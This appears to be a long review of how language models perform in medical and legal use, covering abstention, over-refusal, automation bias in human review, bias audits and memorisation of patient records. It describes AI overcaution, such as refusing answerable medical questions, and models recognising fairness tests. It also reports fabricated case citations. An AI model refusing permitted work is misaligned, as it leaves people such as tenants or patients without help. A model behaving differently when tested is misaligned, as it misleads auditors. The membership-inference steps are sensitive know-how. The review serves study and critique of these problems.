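A model that abstains well on one kind of question may not do so on another. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to answer "NA". About a third of all answers treated the microbe as real, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, yet its guessing rate on the original AA-Omniscience was 81%. An invented name may be easier to recognise as unknown than a missing detail about something real. The leading model also varied by field.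 In the 2025 AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law and Grok 4 in health. Hospitals and law firms therefore need to measure abstention on their own kinds of question.

### When a model refuses too much

A model can avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have scored 0 on their test and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tried, because most of the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for errors. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, and beat the one that always refused.

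Refusing can also harm people. In the NOHARM study of primary care questions, doing nothing carried more potential for severe harm than following even the worst model's advice. A tenant who has an eviction hearing within days and can't afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask, and a refusal may send them to a worse source, such as a stranger on a forum.

Refusals do the most damage when the model could have answered the question, as was probably true of many of Claude Fable 5's refusals of medical exam questions. Frequent refusals also don't guarantee that the remaining answers are good. Of the legal research products in the 2024 tests, Ask Practical Law AI most often failed to give a usable answer, yet its complete answers were still unreliable.

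Refusing is most justified when a wrong answer would stop someone from getting help. Someone wrongly told they have 60 days to appeal may not call a lawyer until the real deadline has passed, whereas a refusal might have led them to call right away.

A model that is unsure can also give a less precise answer instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn", which is less useful but more likely to be true. A chatbot that isn't sure of an appeal deadline can still tell the tenant that there is one, that it may be only a few days away, and that the court clerk can confirm the date.

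## Does human review catch the errors?

Most safeguards in medicine and law rely on a person reading the output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads and signs the visit note, and a lawyer looks up the cited cases. The protection this provides depends on the share of errors the reader catches.

Suppose a hospital's tool drafts 100,000 notes a year and 1% of them contain a serious error. If the doctors who review the drafts catch 80% of those 1,000 errors, the other 200 end up in patients' records. To catch the 800, the doctors also have to read 99,000 notes that contain no serious error. At two minutes a note, reviewing all 100,000 takes more than 3,300 hours.

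The 80% catch rate is made up, and a real one would depend on the kind of error. If half the errors are invented details, of which doctors catch 90%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 40%, then 350 of the 1,000 errors get through. A better model makes fewer errors, but this also makes reviewing duller. With one serious error per 1,000 notes, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day gets one about every ten weeks, and it's hard to stay alert for that long. Still, even if the doctors stopped reading altogether, only 100 errors would get through, half the 200 that get through with the original model and an 80% catch rate.

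### Patients who use a chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom is usually the only person who reviews the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public. The models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using them identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

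The models could nearly always name the condition, so most of the failures must have come from the exchange between person and model. The writer of a test case has already picked out the relevant facts, but a patient has to decide what to mention. They may describe a terrible headache without mentioning their stiff neck, and the model may not prompt them for it. The patient then has to recognise the right answer, which may be one of several listed. Models have improved since this study, but higher scores on written cases wouldn't show that they have become better at these exchanges with patients.

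### Doctors who consult a model

An early trial found little sign that doctors get more out of a model than patients do, although knowing which facts matter should help them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate. For each case, all the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the tests they would order next. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

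The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it had some advantages. The researchers had refined its instructions beforehand and gave it each case in full, while nine of the 25 doctors who got GPT-4 had used such a tool at most once. The 92% is also imprecise because it comes from three runs through six cases.

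Later trials have had more favorable results for doctors working with a model. A second trial led by Goh, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested decisions about what to do next, which depend more on the patient's circumstances. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points in that trial of 92 doctors. Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

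*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were French kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered each case alone, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. Their final top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. The doctors without AI had no other reference sources either, which made them easier to outperform than the comparison group in Goh's first trial, which tested GPT-4.

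The doctors answered twice, so the trial shows whether they corrected their mistakes after seeing the model's answer. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, even though the right diagnosis was on the screen.

The opposite mistake was rare, with only one of 69 initially correct answers becoming wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the error rate among doctors who received a bad suggestion could be higher.

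Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors to work with a model. The table lists it with the two other diagnostic trials. The trials used different scoring, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
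| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In all three trials the model alone did better than the doctors who used it. But the trials used written cases, which present selected facts about one problem. In a real consultation somebody has to find those facts first, so the results don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. They do show that reviewers reject good advice as well as bad.

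### When the advice is wrong

These trials barely tested whether reviewers reject bad output, which is their main job. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which researchers call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured automation bias in 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each was given six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put mistakes into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

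Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole gap, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad AI advice is worse than no AI advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. A tool that is wrong in half of its cases should make people suspicious fairly quickly. Doctors may be easier to fool if they see one bad recommendation after a hundred good ones.

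Doctors trained in AI can also benefit greatly when the model's advice is sound. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 such doctors. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, those with access to a large language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the rest.

Studies of older image-reading software show that experience only partly protects people from the software's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share they classified correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and gave a wrong one in 12 of the 40 test cases, so these figures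 don't predict the error rate in a real clinic.

Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In a small study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at the same scans with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the software had missed when they read without prompts, but only 39% when they read with them. A doctor who reads a fluent visit note may likewise stop thinking about what the note should include.

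Some cases are hard for both people and models, which explains some of what looks like automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses as they talked. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. So a human reviewer, like a second model, makes some of the same mistakes as the model under review.

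The assistant still did more good than harm in that study. It raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the cases were deliberately hard, the doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Warnings about particular answers can reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. But the errors were planted deliberately, so the three other models were not especially likely to share them.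 They would probably be worse at flagging ChatGPT's natural mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

Relying on software may also make people worse at working without it. Sánchez reports a study of four Polish centres where 19 experienced doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall, since the study was not randomised. If the loss of skill is real, it weakens review slowly and is hard to notice, because the same doctor still signs the notes but may catch fewer errors in year five than in year one.

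### When the model reviews the doctor

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to review clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see patients and make the decisions. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads the record as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may then ignore it.

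*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. Outside doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The doctors also rated only what was in the record, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, they could look better without treating anyone differently. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

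*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later, stricter trial at the same company's clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients, and it makes a large benefit unlikely.

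In the notes from a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Better decisions may not show up in a two-week count of failures, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, after the tool checked her work, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. A child like that might have seemed fine throughout the two-week count. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

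The clinicians often didn't act on good alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28%.

Korom and colleagues had seen the same problem in the first month of their study. Clinicians who saw the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but hid. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers, and the unresolved alerts fell substantially. The later trial added no such incentives, which may partly explain why its results were weaker.

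### Invented cases in court

Court records show what happens when lawyers' review fails. The first case to become well known was *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline injury case mentioned earlier, in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake decisions instead of correcting the error.

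Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists 1,455 such matters from around the world as of 17 May 2026. *Mata* wasn't quite the first, as the database includes a Brazilian ruling from that April. Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, generally includes a matter only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI tool made up. An accusation from the other side isn't normally enough. (The total of 2,203 mentioned earlier comes from a tracker of the same kind.)

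Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used Charlotin's data to find out who files these documents in the United States. By October 2025, the database had 160 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. Of the firms in the lawyers' cases, half had a single lawyer and another 40% had two to 25. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

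The tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's tools and three involved Lexis's, so buying a product made for lawyers doesn't remove the need to check. These figures don't show that ChatGPT is worse than the others, because far more lawyers use it. Similarly, a high number of cases from small firms wouldn't by itself show that they are more prone to errors, because they make up much of the profession.

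In all these cases somebody got caught, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people filed in total. If the 1,455 bad filings came from 100,000 documents, review failed about once in 69 times; if they came from ten million, it failed about once in 6,900. The count could be growing because lawyers are checking less, because more of them use AI, or because judges have learned to look for errors. It also leaves out errors that no court noticed and those in contracts or letters of advice, which a judge may never read.

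The record shows that human review can fail even to notice that a case doesn't exist, which is its easiest task. The database probably misses a larger share of the real cases that lawyers misdescribed than of the invented ones, because misdescriptions take longer to expose.

In litigation, opposing lawyers gain by finding mistakes in a brief, and the judge may look up the cases too. In a hospital, nobody reads a visit note with that motive, and the next doctor to open it will usually assume it is right.

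### Where review works

Review works best when checking is much quicker than doing the work. Sánchez suggests this is why AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis. When software marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can check it by looking, whereas a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that would have produced one. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work.

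Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, and the evidence on open-ended work is more mixed than the review suggests. The review counts Goh's first trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but the kidney trial found a clear benefit. Ease of checking still matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output.

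The people who most want help from a model are often less able to review its answers. A housing lawyer can quickly see when an answer about withholding rent cites the wrong kind of case, but may be unable to judge an answer about immigration. A tenant in court without a lawyer may be unable to judge either answer.

Effective review also depends on time. Lawyers with heavy caseloads and little support still skip checking whether a case exists, although anyone can do it. Penda found that alerts were awkward to act on if they arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, so it moved them earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small trial with simulated emergencies, teams with a model were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. They often stopped talking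 to each other to read its output, and in three of the 18 scenarios every team that had the model chose a wrong answer.

It probably also helps if reviewers form a view before seeing the model's. The kidney specialists had to commit to an answer first, and Penda's clinicians had already written theirs. A doctor using a drafting tool sees the draft note first, and by the end of a long clinic may remember less about the patient than the note contains. It would help to read the note before the next patient comes in and to jot down allergies and doses during the visit.

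A hospital can measure how well its doctors review draft notes by planting 100 known errors in them, with the doctors' agreement, and counting how many the doctors correct. It can then remove any they missed before the notes enter the record. If the doctors catch 40, the hospital in the opening example should expect 600 serious errors a year to get through instead of 200.

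## Do the models treat people fairly?

Human review catches little unfair treatment, because a single answer rarely reveals it. If a triage tool recommends that a woman with chest pain see a doctor tomorrow, the nurse who checks the advice may find it reasonable. The nurse can't see that the tool would have recommended that a man with the same symptoms go to the emergency department today. Somebody has to decide which differences would be unfair, then compare many answers to find them.

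### When is a difference unfair?

In medicine, treating two groups differently can be right. A model should suggest a pregnancy test for a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain but not for a 30-year-old man. Binkyte and colleagues also allow for legitimate differences between groups, such as disease risks that depend on sex.

Other differences have no medical basis. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. In another study it cites, men and women in an emergency department had similar pain scores, but 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid. Models learn from text that this health system produced,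 so they could reproduce the same biases.

Some differences in treatment are hard to classify as fair or unfair. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three models recommended different levels of urgency for identical symptoms depending on the patient's socioeconomic status. They recommended more urgent care for poorer patients, apparently because they treated those patients as having less access to care. This advice is sensible for a patient without a family doctor, but it may lead to an unnecessary emergency bill for a patient who has one.

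Law is stricter, because courts should decide like cases alike and must ignore some characteristics entirely. A judge can't consider a tenant's race, even if it would help predict whether the tenant will pay the rent. Following precedent closely may not be enough to make a model a good judge. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did. But its decisions closely matched those of students, whom few people would want as judges.

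### Three tests

Researchers mostly test for unfairness in three ways:

1. Swap test: change only the person's group and compare the answers. For example, the tester sends the same case once about a man and once about a woman.
2. Error rates: compare how often the tool is wrong for each group. Does it miss the same share of ill women as of ill men, and wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones?
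3. Meaning of a score: check that a score means the same for each group. If 80% of the men flagged as high-risk turn out to be ill, so should 80% of the women.

The swap test can use invented cases because it doesn't require knowing what happened to the patient. The other two tests require real outcomes and a record of each person's group.

A tool usually can't pass both tests. Suppose it flags patients who may have a heart condition, which affects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In each group, it misses 20% of the ill patients, and 80% of the patients it flags are ill.

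| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 800 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a healthy patient in group A is four times as likely to get one. This follows from the arithmetic. If *b* is the share of the group that is ill, *v* the share of flags that are right and *m* the share of ill patients missed, the share of healthy patients flagged is

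*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

When *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the result depends only on *b*. The maker could cut group A's false flags from 100 to 25 without missing more ill patients, which would bring the group's rate down to 5%. But then 94% of the flags in group A would be right, compared with 80% in group B, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Young and Matthews explain in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) that Chouldechova proved this conflict is general. If the groups' base rates differ, it can be avoided only in special cases, such as when a tool never makes a mistake.

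Which test should take priority depends on what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. If they get a harmless heart scan, doctors may care more that a flag means the same for every patient. Equal error rates seem much more important when a court uses the tool to predict who will commit a crime if released before trial, because people in group A who would have committed no crime are then four times as likely to stay in jail as such people in group B.

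### Audits of medical advice

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is the largest medical audit. It tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs in total.

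According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, nine models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. All nine showed these patterns, which neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified. Extra care can harm patients, for example when they undergo invasive procedures they don't need.

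For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews added invented names to records from a Boston emergency department and had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 cases, once with a male patient and once with a female one. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally often, so many of them may reflect unstable answers rather than bias. DeepSeek-V3.1's results are more worrying, because it rated the woman as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse.

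DeepSeek nevertheless did well on another test, so a hospital that ran only that test would have missed the problem. Young and Matthews compared its ratings with which patients the hospital admitted, and found that a given rating meant nearly the same for men and women.

Removing the patient's name, age and sex from the case reduced the share of pairs in which Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% that changed when the same question was repeated. It also eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women, but part of that bias returned when the researchers left the age in. Doctors often need to know a patient's age and sex, so hiding them is rarely practical outside a narrow task. When asked to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the human triage ratings, and four changed their answers more often when the patient's sex changed.

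The same researchers found far less bias in their November 2026 pain study. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, mostly on 50 cases written by a clinician, and compared a White man with patients of seven other combinations of race and sex. They found no reliable difference in any of the 1,386 comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. In 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the clinician's cases, they could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

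The results for opioids are less certain because that experiment was smaller, with only six cases, and couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Six differences within individual models remained significant under a weaker correction, and all of them favoured Black patients.

In this test, a patient's recommended treatment depended much more on the hospital's choice of software than on the patient's race or sex. For the same White man, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Running one model, Gemma 3 12B, through a different service raised its share of high-dose recommendations by about 25 percentage points. Differences like these also fail to treat like cases alike, but a comparison between groups of patients doesn't detect them.

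Race and sex may not be the characteristics that matter most. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit that judged models against patients' outcomes. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. In one set of results from *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), mentioning a history of substance use changed 26% of the scores. Mentioning that the patient had no such history changed 13%, so perhaps half of the effect comes from adding any detail at all.

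### Audits of legal judgments and advice

Early audits found clear racial bias. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (*What's in a Name?*, 2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for instance during negotiations over a car. Names common among Black women led to the least favourable outcomes. Adding a relevant number to the request could remove the bias, but descriptive details sometimes made it worse.

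Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models texts in standard English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, without mentioning race. They then asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about the speakers. The models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American English of crimes and sentencing them to death. Training on human feedback, the usual way to make a model more polite, didn't remove this prejudice and could widen the gap between what models said openly about race and how they judged the speakers.

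Dialect still has a large effect on newer models' judgments. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts that differed in dialect but not in content. When a text was in African American English, the models were on average 77 percentage points less likely to call it professional in tone and 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable. All 19 models showed both gaps.

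Some people would also call an informal message unprofessional, so the 77 points overstate the prejudice. But informality doesn't justify the lower intelligence ratings that most of the models gave. Törnberg didn't ask about crimes, so the study doesn't show whether newer models would still convict people for their dialect.

Names had the opposite effect on hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have slightly overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors most often look for, while leaving the prejudice about dialect alone. An audit that used only names would miss that prejudice.

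A test from family law is closer to what people ask chatbots. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. They named the parents Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. They then gave one parent at a time a problem, such as depression or violence.

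When one parent had been repeatedly violent towards the other, GPT-5 nano gave the violent parent an average of 2% of the parenting time if that parent was Adam and 22% if it was Eve. With neutral labels instead of names, it gave 15% to the parent in Adam's position and 5% to the one in Eve's. Each average comes from at most 20 answers, and the answers for Eve varied widely, so the researchers rightly call the results preliminary.

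The Czech example also shows that accurate predictions can be unfair. The law doesn't favour either sex, but in 2024 Czech courts gave the mother sole custody in 64.5% of cases. A model that learns from past outcomes could predict them well and still mislead a father about his rights.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to audit

An older risk score gives each person one number, so an auditor can collect the numbers and compare groups. A foundation model makes no single decision to check this way. A hospital may use it for both triage and pain treatment, and it may show bias only in triage. Even general tests of bias don't settle which model to buy. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten such tests on ten leading models, and the tests found bias but disagreed about which models had more of it.

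The bias a study finds also depends on how the model learns who is asking. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. In one request, a person who worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay asked whether the employer was breaking the law. The researchers signalled race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. Dialect and plain statements often changed the answers, while names and earlier conversations made little difference on average. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

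The choice of name can affect the results. In the pain study, one model appeared to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's, but almost all of the gap came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ordinary ratings. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) also found that name bias in six models depended heavily on the sentence around the name.

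Training a model to be less biased may not work in every setting. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained a model to give matching tweets in standard and African American English the same ratings. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time. The improvement was much less consistent when it saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Telling a model to be fair isn't reliable either, since socioeconomic status still affected triage despite a direct instruction to ignore it.

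A product maker who fine-tunes a model could also plausibly undo the developer's fairness fix. None of these studies tested this directly, but ordinary medical fine-tuning made one small model much more willing to comply with harmful requests. The product maker therefore has to repeat the fairness tests on the finished product, with enough people from each group to reveal a difference.

### Are the test cases too artificial?

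Critics can reasonably doubt what tests that change one word in a written case show, because real patients don't differ so neatly. Experts reviewed the answers marked correct in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of invented cases for hiring, lending and triage. They agreed with only 67% of the triage answers, compared with 92% of the lending answers. A clinician rejected three triage cases in which the answer marked correct was to decline the patient, because triage decides who is seen first and doesn't turn anyone away.

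Badly designed cases can also hide bias. In a pilot for the pain study, each case included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time. Those two models would have appeared unbiased because they made no judgment of their own.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, cases from *AgentFairBench* with only the names changed. When shown four identical applications together under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time.

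Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications. The models then called it a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no reliable difference between racial groups. The lack of a difference is therefore probably not due to the models recognising the test. The test could have missed small effects, though, especially in lending and triage. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference the researchers measured.

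Tests that use real records are more realistic, but they don't always find more bias. *EQUITRIAGE* used real records and found a lot of bias. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool that helps a Los Angeles court check debt claims when the defendant hasn't responded. Changing the defendants' names to suggest different races and sexes made no meaningful difference to the tool's accuracy. The tool checks seven fixed requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. Questions this specific probably leave less room for a name to affect the answer than an open request for advice does.

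Every swap test is somewhat artificial, because it holds everything else constant. That's useful for showing that a word such as "woman" caused the change. But if patients who need an interpreter have shorter notes, a tool may miss more of their illnesses even though changing the language on the form has no effect. Only error rates for real patients would reveal this. The team behind the largest medical audit plans to try models in hospitals next, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

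### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes. A rule published in the Federal Register in 2024 applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which can include AI. The rule covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

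This duty is easier to apply to a risk calculator with a field for race than to a language model. The language model may have no such field, but the notes it processes can indicate race through the patient's name, address and way of speaking.

The duty still appears to be in force. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), it did so because the health department (HHS) had extended the law to gender identity. HHS (2026) announced that the rule's core protections remain in effect. The American College of Radiology reports that the department has removed several online compliance guides and reorganised itself, leaving its plans for enforcement unclear.

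HHS has also narrowed what counts as discrimination under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that drops "disparate impact", the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more. This matters for AI because software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The older algorithm underrated Black patients' needs because it relied on a measure that looks neutral, the cost of their past care.

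The European Union has made it easier to use the personal data needed to compare error rates. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act, summarised in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes allow organisations, under strict safeguards, to process personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. This applies to all AI systems, not only those the Act classes as high-risk. The main obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

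## Can the models keep medical and legal confidences?

Medical and legal secrets can leak through AI models in two ways. A model that learned from patients' records may repeat parts of them to someone else. Whatever a doctor, lawyer, patient or client types into a chatbot also usually reaches a company that may store it, train on it or have to hand it over in court. Reducing both risks requires careful training as well as a strict contract about stored chats, because each addresses only one of them.

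### How a model memorises a record

Training on a passage makes a model slightly more likely to predict that passage's words. Thousands of notes contain "no known drug allergies", so the model learns the phrase as a general pattern. A patient's phone number appears in very few notes, and training on other text tends to cancel its small effect. But if the model trains on the same note many times, the small effects add up, and the model may memorise the number, meaning that it can complete the number from the words before it.

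Medical notes carry a particular risk of memorisation because doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next. Deleting exact duplicates before training only partly reduces this risk. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that the usual methods of removing duplicates miss altered copies.

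Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. Suppose someone has a patient's referral letter about back pain and suspects that a clinic trained a model on it.

1. They run the letter through the model and measure how well the model predicts each word.
2. They do the same with similar letters that were not in the training data.
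3. If the model predicts the patient's letter much better than the others, it probably learned from it.

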